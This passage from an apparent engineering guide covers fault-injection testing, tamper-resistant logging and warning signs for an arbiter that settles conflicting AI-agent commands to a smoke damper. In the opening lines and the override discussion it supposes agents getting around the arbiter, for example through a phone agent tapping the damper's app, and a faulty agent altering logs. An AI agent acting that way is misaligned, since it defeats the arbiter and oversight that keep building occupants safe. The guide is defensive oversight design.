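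Their system also shows why the retry test must include apps made for people. One of its agents runs on a phone and operates manufacturers' apps by tapping the screen. If the energy agent could operate the damper's app this way, it could bypass the arbiter.

A program placed between the agents and the equipment can introduce the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one that reads each call, alters it or leaves it unchanged, passes it on and records what it did. Its random choices use a fixed seed, so a tester can repeat the same faults after a repair. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that existing network tools can also lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt messages.

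The tester must check that each fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, usually because the agent never used the tool that was meant to fail. The experimenters excluded the trials without a fault. Counting them as passes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

### What to log

A log should let an investigator work out why the damper moved and what would have happened otherwise. For each decision, the arbiter should record:

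- every message it received, including losing and rejected ones, with the sender, sequence number, arrival time and the time of the sensor reading behind it
- the stage that settled the dispute, and the version of the ranking in force
- the command it sent, and the position the damper actually reached
- for a language model, its version, its full input and output, and how long it took
- for a person, what the screen showed, the answer and when it came.

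The log needs to include the messages that lost, because a log of winners can't show that a smoke command arrived and was overruled. It also needs arrival times, because the same messages in a different order can produce a different result, as with the shared-memory arbiter. The tester can check the log by replaying a day's messages through a copy of the arbiter. The copy should reproduce every decision except those made by a model or a person, which it has to take from the log.

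A separate program should keep the log, so that a faulty agent can't alter it. In the system of Zhan and colleagues, the agent that keeps the records can't command any device, and it saved all 153 events in their trials. *S5-SHB Agent* stores digital fingerprints of its records in a blockchain, which reveals later changes but doesn't help if a record was wrong or incomplete from the start.

### Signs of failure in operation

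Some problems appear only after months of use, and the log can reveal them before they cause harm.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| One agent's commands are overridden more and more often | The agent is faulty, its model has changed, or it is starving |
| The damper keeps reversing | Two controllers are taking turns, or a sensor is wavering near a threshold |
| The manager's queue grows, or answers get faster without getting better | Too many disputes reach a person, or approval fatigue has set in |
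| The default action or the last stage settles more disputes | An earlier stage is failing or running out of time |
| The damper takes longer to close | Wear or dirt is using up the time budget |

The override count can rise even when the scheme is working. In the ventilator simulations, an auditing agent corrected 2.5% of the plans for mild cases and 11.5% for severe ones, because the severe cases were harder. The damper's operator should therefore compare a cold week with other cold weeks. An override count of zero also needs checking, since the agents may have found a way around the arbiter.

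Regular tests reveal faults that ordinary operation hides. Fairfax County calls for an automatic weekly test of every device in a smoke control system, and a warning within 200 seconds if a device doesn't confirm that it has worked. A warning at 200 seconds would come almost three minutes after this damper's deadline, so the arbiter should raise the alarm 30 seconds after smoke arrives if the damper hasn't confirmed that it is shut.
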